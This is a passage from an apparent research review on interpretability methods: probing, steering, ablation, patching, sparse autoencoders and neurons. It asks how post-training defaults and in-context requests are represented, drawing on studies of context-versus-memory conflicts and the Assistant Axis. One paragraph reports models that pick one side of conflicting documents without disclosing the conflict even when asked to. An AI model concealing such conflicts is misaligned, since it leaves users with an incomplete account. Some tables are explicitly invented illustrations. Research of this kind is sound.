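A clear difference shows that the request shifts the activations consistently. Anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts also ends up in v, so their wording needs to match closely. An average may also predict individual cases poorly. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) computed a direction from questions on which a model followed the prompt and questions on which it answered from memory. They used it to predict on which other questions the model would switch to following the prompt after DPO training. The direction predicted this with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the model's preference between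 the two answers before training.

One test is to measure the angle between a default direction and a context direction. In 1,536 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√1536 ≈ 0.026. Gupta and Gupta found a cosine of 0.146 between two directions related to the use of context. That is 5.7 times the chance level, though squaring it gives a shared variance of only 2%. The directions are therefore close to orthogonal but reliably not exactly so, which leaves open whether changing one affects the other.

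Comparing checkpoints is also difficult because training can rotate the direction a probe measures, so a probe trained on one checkpoint may be inaccurate on the next. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes for truth before and after several kinds of fine-tuning. After one kind of character training, the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. One of their findings about that training held when they retrained the probe but not when they used the original.

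Rotation doesn't always hurt a probe's performance. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to successors that had been instruction-tuned or distilled (fine-tuned on another model's outputs). The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test, and the angle did not predict the change. A probe's score depends only on movement along w, so rotation into dimensions at right angles to w doesn't affect it.

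But AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, and measuring an interaction requires the size of the shift. Suppose a request for bluntness moves the residual stream by 2 units both before and after post-training, but post-training rotates the direction of that shift by 35 degrees. The old probe would then measure a shift of 2 × cos 35° ≈ 1.6 units. With the 66-degree rotation from the character training, it would measure 0.8. Post-training would seem to have weakened the context's effect, although it had changed only the direction.

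Retraining the probe on each checkpoint fixes this, but a new probe can find information that later layers don't use, so reporting both versions is safer. Sturgeon and colleagues also put each retrained probe on a common scale by setting its average score to 0 for known falsehoods and 1 for known truths. In Llama 3.3 70B, their probe trained on plain text worked well on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. This complicates our question because base models have no chat format of their own.

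### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to the stream, and ablation removes whatever lies along it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Here α sets the strength and v̂ is v scaled to length one. If steering makes replies blunter, later layers respond to v. If ablation removes the effect of the colleague's request, that effect depended on something along v. Neither result shows that v carries only the request.

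Adding any large enough vector will disturb a model, so researchers compare v with random vectors of equal length. Gupta and Gupta's starting model, a small instruction-tuned Qwen, followed the prompt on 46.7% of test questions. Steering with v raised this to 56.9%, while random vectors left it at about 46%. Gupta and Gupta also checked how much the intervention changed next-token probabilities overall and whether general test scores fell. A null result at one layer is weak evidence, because the effect can vary widely between layers. In a Llama model, subtracting the direction at layer 15 cut prompt-following by 20 percentage points relative to random vectors, but subtracting it at layer 21 cut it by only 2.

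Random directions make a poor control for ablation. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the vector's length, so removing it does almost nothing. A fairer comparison removes directions that carry about as much variation as v but concern something else. Tsatsos built 38 such control directions to study rotation, using labels like whether a prompt began with "How".

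Comparing a result with one control is also not enough. Gupta and Gupta identified a set of components that seemed to write the direction into the stream, and removing them lowered the signal by 0.174. Removing 100 random sets of components lowered it by 0.141 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so a drop of 0.174 was unremarkable. Removing the attention heads they had found by a different method lowered it by 0.638, more than removing any of the random sets did.

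The way researchers count answers can hide an effect too. Suppose we calculate the share of blunt replies among those that are clearly blunt or clearly gentle:

| | Blunt | Gentle | Neither | Blunt ÷ (blunt + gentle) | Blunt ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% |
| Ablation | 30 | 15 | 55 | 67% | 30% |

The intervention halved the number of blunt replies, but the usual rate did not change because it counts only the replies that could still be classified. Gupta and Gupta found this problem in their own data. When they fixed the set of questions in advance and counted all of them, one effect grew from −0.040 to −0.162. They recommend reporting the share of undecided answers alongside the rate. In the table, that share also shows that ablation mostly broke the replies and did not make them gentler.

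### Erasing a concept

Ablating one direction may leave the same information elsewhere. Concept erasure tries to remove everything about a property that a linear probe could use. For a property with two values, a probe trained by logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess if the two groups have the same average activation. Projecting out the difference in means achieves this, because

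(I − v̂v̂ᵀ)(μ₁ − μ₀) = v − v = 0,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and v is their difference. LEACE, a method from 2023, equalizes the averages while changing the activations as little as possible.

If the model still responds to the colleague's wish after we erase the default, the response did not need any linear trace of the default where we erased it. But later layers are not linear, so they may use information that linear erasure leaves behind. Suppose a model marks a property's presence with the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and its absence with (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so linear erasure removes nothing, but a later layer could still detect whether the signs match. The information may also survive at earlier tokens, where attention heads can retrieve it. Erasure also removes properties correlated with the target. If the model is gentle about essays and curt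 about spreadsheets, erasing its default tone may also erase the difference between essays and spreadsheets.

Gupta and Gupta combined steering with removal by adding one of their two nearly orthogonal directions while continuously projecting out the other. The added direction kept its effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, projection alone had raised prompt-following from 46.7% to 50.4%, and the added direction brought it only to 54.7%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that there was little room left to improve, but the result might equally mean that the two directions are not fully independent.

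### Patching activations

Steering can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use, whereas activation patching uses values that the model produced itself. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, save some activations, and insert them while the model processes a target prompt. If the prompts differ only in what the colleague wants, and the reply switches to match the source prompt, the patched activations carry enough information about her wish to change the reply.

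Comparisons between patches need to allow for their size. Usama and Chang patched the five layers that a system prompt changed most and the five it changed least. Patching the most-changed layers usually had the larger effect, which they take as causal confirmation. But those patches also changed the activations most, so we would expect some difference. They also measured the effect crudely, as the fraction of lines that looked like code on ten coding questions per model.

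Patching a whole stream transfers everything in it. To isolate one variable, Minder and colleagues patched only the part along a single direction u:

h̃ = (I − P)h_target + P h_source, with P = uuᵀ and u of length one.

They froze the model's weights and trained u to maximize the probability of the source prompt's answer in the patched run. They could then replace the source's value with a constant, +6 to follow the prompt or −6 to ignore it. Without any written instruction, their fine-tuned model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of questions. This shows that one number was enough to control whether the model followed the prompt, which is a stronger result than a probe could give.

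It doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses that number. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which patching works through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose the stream has two entries. The first is 2 when the colleague wants bluntness and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in practice, though a positive value would make the reply blunt. Training might find the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes them. With the source (2, 0) and the target (0, 0), the patched stream is

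h̃ = (0, 0) + ½ · (2 + 0) · (1, 1) = (1, 1).

The second entry is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs, and the reply turns blunt. The model ordinarily produces blunt replies some other way, so the experiment's apparent success is misleading. Patching the whole stream would reveal this, because (2, 0) has no effect. It is a warning sign when a subspace patch has a larger effect than the full patch containing it, or when any activation falls outside the range seen in ordinary runs.

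### Learned dictionaries

All these tests need a candidate direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply thousands by learning to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a shared strength fᵢ but separate vectors for the base and post-trained models. If the base model's vector is close to zero, post-training may have introduced that feature. A feature for unrequested gentleness might then appear only after post-training, beside a feature for requested bluntness that both models share.

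That would be a promising lead, but it would depend on the dictionary as much as on the model. The sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two features that usually occur together, so the dictionary can merge features that the model keeps separate if the data contains too few unusual combinations. The penalty can also shrink one model's vector for a shared feature to zero, which makes the feature look new. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated features, split features and features that change with the random seed among the known problems.

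Reusing one SAE across checkpoints sometimes works. Tsatsos cites a test on Mistral 7B in which an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. But for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Whichever SAE they use, researchers still have to steer or patch a feature to learn whether the model relies on it.

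### Directions or neurons?

Unlike directions and dictionary features, which depend on the researcher's choices, neurons are built into the model. In the part of a layer that processes each token separately, each neuron computes one number, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds the result times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, we cannot freely rotate the neuron axes as we can those of the residual stream.

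Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These readings rely on the J-lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

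Other recent work also favors neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For the same rise in loss, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, so the computation as a whole may remain hard to follow even if each neuron is readable.

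The 1% figure concerns *unrelated* concepts, but "gentle by default" and "gentle on request" are very closely related, so the figure does not make it likely that different neurons handle the default and the context. Neurons are still useful because researchers can compare the same neuron before and after training without learning a dictionary first. Shone and Dunlap do this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), and in one case study they find that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Attention heads would need a separate analysis.

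### A complete experiment

A direct test would train one base model with SFT on gentle feedback, then with DPO on comparisons that favor gentle replies. Each stage would also need a *twin* model, trained on the same drafts for the same number of steps but with gentle and blunt feedback favored equally often. Without twins, the test could not separate the effect of learning to be gentle from the effect of training itself. For example, Gupta and Gupta's SFT on conflicts between prompt and memory raised prompt-following by 6.3 percentage points, but by only 4.4 points relative to a control trained without conflicts. They repeated their main training runs with four random seeds, which would be sensible here too.

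Every checkpoint would review the same few hundred drafts under four conditions:

| Condition | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Irrelevant | The office is near the station, and by custom the cleaners start upstairs before seven o'clock. |
| Relevant | The two are close colleagues, and by custom they criticize each other's drafts without softening anything. |
| Reverse | The two are close colleagues, and by custom they criticize each other's drafts without hurting anyone. |

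The three texts have the same number of words and should also have the same number of tokens. Each needs several paraphrases, because wording alone can change the result substantially, as it did for Greiche and colleagues. All checkpoints would receive the texts in the same plain-text format, and the post-trained ones would also be tested separately in a chat format.

For each draft, we write a blunt and a gentle version of the same criticism, equal in length, and let L be the log of the blunt version's probability divided by the gentle version's. The response to context is then

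R = L(relevant) − L(reverse),

and the interaction is R after post-training minus R in the base model. Repeating the subtraction with the twin in place of the base model isolates the part due to gentleness training. Some invented results show why all four conditions are needed:

| Checkpoint | No context | Irrelevant | Relevant | Reverse | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 4.0 |
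| SFT | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −3.8 | 4.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 2.3 |

SFT has shifted the default without changing how strongly the model responds to the stated wish. After DPO, the interaction is 2.3 − 4.0 = −1.7. Compared with irrelevant text, a wish for gentleness still lowers L by 2.0, but a wish for bluntness raises it by only 0.3. The model still responds to context, but barely to requests that go against its default. Because L covers only prepared texts, we would also sample full replies and have a judge who doesn't know the condition sort them into blunt, gentle, mixed and unusable. We would count every reply, including the unusable ones.

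We then compute two directions from the models' activations. The default direction, d, is the average difference between the gentle-trained model and its twin on prompts without context. The context direction, c, is the average difference between relevant and reverse prompts within the gentle-trained model. We estimate both on some of the drafts and paraphrases and test them on the rest. Adding d to the twin's activations should make it gentle. If it doesn't, d is not the default, and we stop the experiment.

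We can remove the default by *subtracting* its average contribution, which tests for independent control, or by *projecting out* its whole direction, which tests whether the default and the colleague's wish have different directions. Suppose again that tone is a single number, to which the default adds −3 and the wish adds 2. After subtraction, the number is 2 with the wish and 0 without it, so the response to the wish survives. After projection, the number is 0 in both cases, so the response disappears. If the default and the wish have separate directions and later layers treat them independently, the response survives either method.

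Conversely, removing c should bring R close to zero while leaving the gap between the gentle-trained model and its twin unchanged on prompts without context. We compare both removals with removals of many control directions of similar variance, and repeat them with the normalization factors held fixed. To compare components, we patch the outputs of individual heads and neurons, using patches from the twin to locate the default and patches between relevant and reverse prompts to locate the response to context.

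A small or noisy experiment would nearly always find "no significant change", so that result is not enough to show that something survived. We should decide in advance how much change to tolerate, perhaps 0.4 in R (a tenth of the base model's response), and test whether the change is reliably smaller than that.

| Kind of separation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Probes for the default and for the request both beat their controls and a text-only classifier, and each works whatever the value of the other. | Even flexible probes cannot recover one of them once the other is held constant. |
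| Different directions | Projecting out d leaves R within the margin, and projecting out c leaves the default within its own margin. | Projecting out either one removes both effects, far more than control directions do. |
| Independent control | Subtracting the default's shift removes the default but leaves R within the margin, and weakening c leaves the default alone. | At every layer and strength that works, changing one also changes the other. |
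| Different components | Patching one set of heads and neurons changes only the default, and patching another changes only R. | The same set controls both, with more overlap than either has with an unrelated task. |

If the interaction is large, c can help locate its cause. Suppose a wish for bluntness still moves the DPO model's activations along c as far as it moves the SFT model's, as measured by probes calibrated for each model, and adding more of c at a later layer restores blunt replies. Then the representation of the wish is probably intact, and a selector is reducing its effect on the reply. If the wish moves the DPO model's activations less far along c, and retrained probes don't detect it elsewhere, post-training has more likely damaged the representation.

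## Is there an internal switch between context and stored knowledge?

For facts, a language model often seems to have such a switch. When a prompt contradicts something the model has stored, the value along a single direction in the residual stream can largely determine which answer the model gives, and researchers can set that value by hand. This is the strongest evidence that a mechanism for choosing between context and stored knowledge can work separately from the information it chooses between. But the same direction didn't help on tasks where the model's prior was a general preference for some outputs over others, and gentleness is more like such a preference than like a fact.

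### Heads that favor different answers

Researchers first looked for the two competing sources of an answer, the context and the model's stored knowledge. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) told GPT-2 XL, an early base model, that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital. They blocked the flow of information between particular tokens and measured how the answer's probability changed.

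When the model answered "Paris", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its attention to the first mention of France made "Paris" less likely. The last token therefore seems to get the stored answer largely from the country's name and the prompt's answer from the city's name. Jin and colleagues call the attention heads that retrieve the stored answer *memory heads* and those that retrieve the prompt's answer *context heads*; both are mainly in later layers. Across eight models, pruning heads that favored the prompt's answer raised the average share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning heads that favored the stored answer raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

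This shows that stored knowledge and context compete, but they can compete without a switch that selects between them. Suppose memory heads add 3 to the score for "Paris" and context heads add 4 to the score for "Rome", so "Rome" wins by 1. If we halve the context heads' contribution, "Paris" wins by 1, even though the model only adds up the two contributions.

A head's label also may not hold for every prompt. Li, Chen and Tong found heads that favored the prompt's answer under one wording and the stored answer under another. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identifies heads through which context affects the output even when nothing in the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge, so a head can carry context without having a special role in conflicts.

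Before a model copies from a text, it must also judge whether the text is relevant. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, found that this step was distinct from copying in ATLAS, a question-answering model trained together with a document search system. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 after a sentence calling Milan the capital, and with a probability of 0.98 after a sentence that said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden. When the researchers removed "in Sweden" from the second sentence, ATLAS answered "Stockholm". It seems to have judged relevance by little more than whether the text mentioned the right country. If a model judges social context as crudely, the word "colleague" might affect its answer more than what the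 prompt says about the colleague.

### Finding the switch

A selector would have to influence this competition without carrying either answer itself. Minder and colleagues designed a task that can reveal one. Each prompt contains a false claim, such as that Paris is in England, and an instruction to follow or ignore it. The two versions of a prompt differ only in that instruction, so any difference between the runs must start there.

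Their measure, *pair accuracy*, counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always answers from the context in the prompt gets half of the individual answers right but scores zero. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B reached 85% to 95% pair accuracy.

To find where Llama handles the instruction, Minder and colleagues copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. They started with the lowest layers and added more until the other answer became likely somewhere inside the model, then dropped the early layers that weren't needed. Patching the remaining layers, 12 to 16, was enough to reverse the decision. The prompt's answer still stayed improbable inside the model until after layer 24, so the patched layers had supplied something that later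 layers used to choose the answer, not the answer itself.

Patching between prompts with the same instruction but different answers showed where each answer entered. The stored answer entered mainly in layers 13 to 18, though it also depended on layer 24, and the prompt's answer entered mainly in layers 24 to 28. The two answers seem to arrive by partly different routes, but the layers for the stored answer overlap with those that handle the instruction. The evidence for a distinct selector therefore comes from what the activations do rather than from a clean separation between layers.

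The single direction that Minder and colleagues used to steer the model without written instructions lies in layer 16. They learned it only once, in the fine-tuned instruct model, and reused it in other versions of Llama:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Pair accuracy when steered |
|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 83%, compared with 95% from written instructions |
| Instruct, not fine-tuned | 73%, far above its score with written instructions |
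| Base, with ten worked examples in the prompt | Higher than the steered fine-tuned model, and higher than its own score with written instructions |
| Base, without examples | 0% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | Little benefit |

The 73% is striking because that model had never trained on the task. The base model's results are harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to its lack of instruction training. Adding worked examples overcame this problem, but the examples also showed the model both ways of answering. So the direction seems to exist before post-training, at least in Llama, although a base model may need a prompt that sets up the task before the direction is useful.

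Minder and colleagues measured how far the activations in each version of Llama moved along this direction when the written instruction changed, without any steering. Versions whose activations moved further also did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908. The instruction therefore normally moves the activations along this direction, which counts against the worry that the direction acts only through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Gemma and Mistral have their own directions, which behave similarly.

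### What training does to the switch

If the direction exists before a model learns to follow the prompt more reliably, training may only need to change how strongly the model uses it. Gupta and Gupta tested this by training one small model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine ways. Three used SFT, one used DPO, and five used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

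When the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, DPO raised the rate at which the model followed the prompt by 9.2 percentage points, averaged over four runs. The two SFT recipes that included conflicts raised it by 4.7 and 6.3 points. DPO's gain was much larger on questions like those used in training, where the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%.

None of the GRPO recipes gained as much as two points by the best available estimate. Four of them trained on ordinary questions, where the reward didn't directly favor the prompt over memory. The fifth rewarded the prompt's answer when it conflicted with memory, but gained only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that on about 61% of training questions, all the sampled answers earned the same reward, which left the algorithm nothing to reinforce. A short round of SFT beforehand barely changed that share, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points. These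 results are specific to these recipes, and other researchers have improved models' use of evidence with reinforcement learning that rewards it directly.

Gupta and Gupta then looked for changes inside the models. They removed each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for resolving conflicts. After SFT, DPO or GRPO, at least seven of those eight were still on the list. None of the conflict heads was among the top eight for recalling a fact. Removing the conflict heads reversed the answer in 84.3% of conflicts but only 0.8% of recall questions. Removing the recall heads somewhat impaired performance on both tasks. This is fairly good evidence that handling a conflict and recalling a fact depend on different components, though handling a conflict partly relies on recall.

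The direction that separates following the prompt from answering from memory was also stable. Gupta and Gupta estimated it before training and at checkpoints during DPO. More than 90% of the gain in prompt-following came in the first fifth of training, but the direction's cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint.

Adding the original direction to the starting model, as described earlier, raised prompt-following from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO model reached 75.9% on the same questions, so the share of DPO's gain that steering recovered was

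(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) ≈ 35%.

Stronger steering recovered 40% of DPO's gain but disturbed the model's other predictions more than Gupta and Gupta's limit allowed. Most of the gain must come from something this intervention can't reproduce. DPO could be using other directions, changing other layers, or making the model better at distinguishing when to follow the prompt. Steering can't do the last of these because it adds the same vector every time.

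Subtracting the direction from the trained models had a larger effect:

| Model | Followed the prompt after subtracting a random vector | After subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 70.1% | 42.5% |
| After SFT on conflicts | 67.2% | 26.7% |

Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains largely depend on mechanisms that existed before training. That's plausible, but the vector they subtracted was large, about half the length of a typical residual stream vector. After the subtraction, both trained models followed the prompt less often than the starting model did on a similar set of questions, so the intervention removed more than the gain from training. A better test would also subtract the vector from the starting model and check whether the gap between the starting and trained models closes.

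The models also became less decisive. In the DPO model, the share of replies that did not clearly give either answer rose from 27% to 41%, which accounts for about half of the fall in prompt-following. The rest came from the model answering from memory more often.

"Pre-existing" here means that the direction and heads were present in an instruction-tuned Qwen model. We can't tell from this experiment whether they came from pretraining or from the post-training by Qwen's developers. The base Llama results favor pretraining, but they come from a different model family and use a direction estimated differently.

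### When stored facts resist

Most prompts don't say which source to trust. We might expect a model to resist more when it knows the fact well, but studies have disagreed about this. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that they were studying different situations, and compared these with the same five models. A prompt might give a single false document, give the document after the model has already answered, or say which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer:

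| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 99% | 98% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| Document after the model's own answer | 85% | 84% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

All five models used only the document essentially every time the prompt included an instruction to do so. That instruction had the largest effect in the study, as we would expect if these models have something like the selector in Llama 3.1, though behavior alone can't confirm that they do.

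Certainty mattered most after a model had committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata estimated certainty from Wikipedia page views for the question's subject. For Claude, each one-unit increase in the natural log of page views lowered the log-odds of following the document by 0.39, so a tenfold increase in views cut the odds by about 60%. When given the document alone, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how famous the subject was.

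Putting the model's earlier answer in the conversation activates its memory but also adds the answer to the context. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a prompt containing one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital, it chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory. Some of the resistance that Jeripity Venkata measured may likewise come from one piece of text competing with another. The same problem could arise with the gentle reviewer in a long conversation, where its earlier gentle replies become context that supports the default.

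Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt also depends on factors that have little to do with certainty. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on conflicts between stored facts and claims in the prompt. In one Qwen3 model, rephrasing the question changed the rate of stored answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, a base model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered that share in several other models.

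Fouilhé and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. On questions about capitals, post-training lowered the rate of stored answers by 10 points in Qwen3. In Ministral 3, the instruct version gave stored answers 41 points more often than the base model, while the reasoning version gave them 14 points less often. Post-training can change how much a model relies on stored knowledge rather than context, but not in a consistent direction.

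None of this rules out a switch, because its setting could depend on any detail of the prompt. But it means that testing one prompt shows the setting for that prompt and perhaps for few others. A developer who finds that a model follows a line of context under one wording can't assume it will still follow that line if the prompt is reworded.

### Priors that are not facts

Minder and colleagues' direction worked beyond simple facts, including in arithmetic problems where the prompt redefined a number. If the prompt sets 5 = 9, a model should evaluate (5 + 1)/2 as 5 if it uses the new value and as 3 if it uses the ordinary one. But both fine-tuning and steering tended to work better when the model only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

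*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks where the model cannot copy the answer from the prompt and the prior is a preference for common outputs. When asked to count a row of identical letters, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B usually answered with a round number. In another task, it correctly decoded the letters of "infidel" one by one and then wrote "infield".

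To locate this preference, they first asked Llama to guess each word before it saw the code, and ranked the words by these prior probabilities. They then compared that ranking with the one each layer produced during the real task. In most layers, the two rankings were correlated on either all of the questions or none of them. The preference therefore appears in some layers and not others, although a correlation doesn't prove that those layers cause the errors.

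They also tried several ways to reduce its influence:

| Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Prompt says not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Steering along Minder and colleagues' direction | 9.5% | Not reported | 3.9% |
| Fine-tuning a single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The fine-tuned models never saw the test answers during training, so they can't have memorized them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama already represented most of what it needed and that the prior interfered. Fine-tuning helped less on tasks where no output is especially common, which supports their interpretation, but fine-tuning may also have taught the model some of the skill.

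The steering result limits how general the switch can be. A sentence in the prompt weakened the preference for common outputs, but steering along the direction that controls factual conflicts did not, so the sentence must have worked at least partly through another mechanism. Steering may have failed because the direction selects between two answers that are already available, whereas counting requires the model to compute the right answer and then give it despite a pull toward another.

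Choosing a source is also different from shaping the reply, for example by being gentle or disclosing a conflict. In *Hidden Commitment*, small models given two documents that supported incompatible answers often gave one side's answer without mentioning the disagreement, even when the prompt asked them to disclose conflicts. In Qwen 0.8B, one direction tracked which document the model used, and steering along it changed the choice. Disclosure of the conflict left a weaker trace in later layers, and steering only partly controlled it.

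### From facts to gentleness

Even if a model had a reliable switch between context and stored knowledge, it might not represent the two separately. Suppose the model represents tone as a single number, which the default sets to −3 and the colleague's wish sets to +2. A selector in an earlier layer could determine which value a later layer writes to the residual stream. Minder and colleagues' method might well find that selector, even though the default and the wish share one direction and the stream never holds both values at once.

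Minder and colleagues found separate routes for stored and contextual answers, but this is weak evidence about tone. A model needs different representations for "Paris" and "London" because they are different words, whereas default gentleness and requested bluntness could be two values of the same quantity.

A factual conflict also ends within a few tokens, once the model has named a city. The gentle reviewer has to stay blunt for several hundred tokens, in what it mentions, the order it follows and the words it uses, and its earlier words become context for later ones. The line about the colleague doesn't contain a blunt reply to copy, so the model has to work out what the relationship implies. That makes the task more like counting than like reporting that the prompt places Paris in England.

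Gupta and Gupta's experiment does involve a trained default, though, because their DPO model learned a general tendency to trust the prompt. The model relied on a direction that already separated following the prompt from answering from memory. In Llama, a written instruction to trust the prompt moves the activations along a direction with the same role. Nobody has shown that training and instructions use the same direction in one model, but if they do, this default and the context that opposes it would share a direction.

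We could test whether the factual switch affects tone by steering along it while the model reviews drafts. The complete experiment described earlier compares a relevant text, which asks for bluntness, with a reverse text, which asks for gentleness. A switch should change how far apart these two replies are. A direction that simply carries tone should move both replies the same way. In invented log-odds of bluntness:

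| Intervention | Relevant text | Reverse text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −5.0 | 4.0 |
| Switch turned toward the default | −2.6 | −3.4 | 0.8 |
| Push along a tone direction | 0.5 | −3.5 | 4.0 |

Minder and colleagues say it is an open question whether the direction also affects other behaviors, such as instruction-following. A positive result would show that a model uses some of the same machinery to weigh facts and social context, but even with a negative result, tone could still have a separate switch.

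The two cases also differ in where the stored content comes from. In the factual experiments, the model learned the stored answer in pretraining, and later training mostly affected how often it gave that answer. The gentle reviewer's default comes from post-training, which may also have changed how much weight the model gives to context. If the model responds weakly to the colleague's wish, either change could be the cause.

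## What does post-training change inside the model?

The gentle reviewer's default comes from post-training, so comparing a model before and after post-training might show where the default is. Researchers haven't found a single location. Post-training seems mostly to change how strongly a model uses directions that pretraining had already produced, and much of the change appears at the few tokens between the user's message and the reply. The best-known candidate for a location is a line called the Assistant Axis, but it measures the effect of a prompt, not of training.

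### The Assistant Axis

A chat model answers as a helpful AI assistant when it isn't told who to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't express it. For each role, they then averaged the middle layer's residual stream over the tokens of the remaining replies. They calculated an average for the default character in the same way, using replies to the same questions with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

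The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the fully played roles:

a = mean(h | default) − mean(h | assigned role).

Moving a model along this line changes its behavior. Qwen still identified itself as Qwen, a language model, when a system prompt assigned it the role of a debugger. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

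None of this shows that the default has a location of its own. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, so the method puts the default and the prompted roles at opposite ends of one line however the model represents them. In the complete experiment described earlier, the default direction came from comparing two models, while the context direction came from comparing two prompts. The Assistant Axis, like the context direction, comes from comparing prompts. It is the average effect of assigning a role, with the sign reversed.

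Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone, to find the directions along which they vary most. In all three models, the first component ran from characters like the bard and the ghost to ones like the reviewer and the consultant. The default lay almost at the end of this component, within 3% of the full range. On the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. The first component also pointed in much the same direction as the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer. The default played no part in the analysis, so the method didn't guarantee these results. Prompted roles therefore differ most along roughly the direction that leads to the default, which is some evidence that this default and this kind of context share a direction.

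However, the analysis included replies in which the model played a role while still calling itself an AI. Models tend to play consultants and reviewers this way, but rarely ghosts. The first component may partly measure how much of the default remained in each role, and if so, we would expect the default to be at one end of that component.

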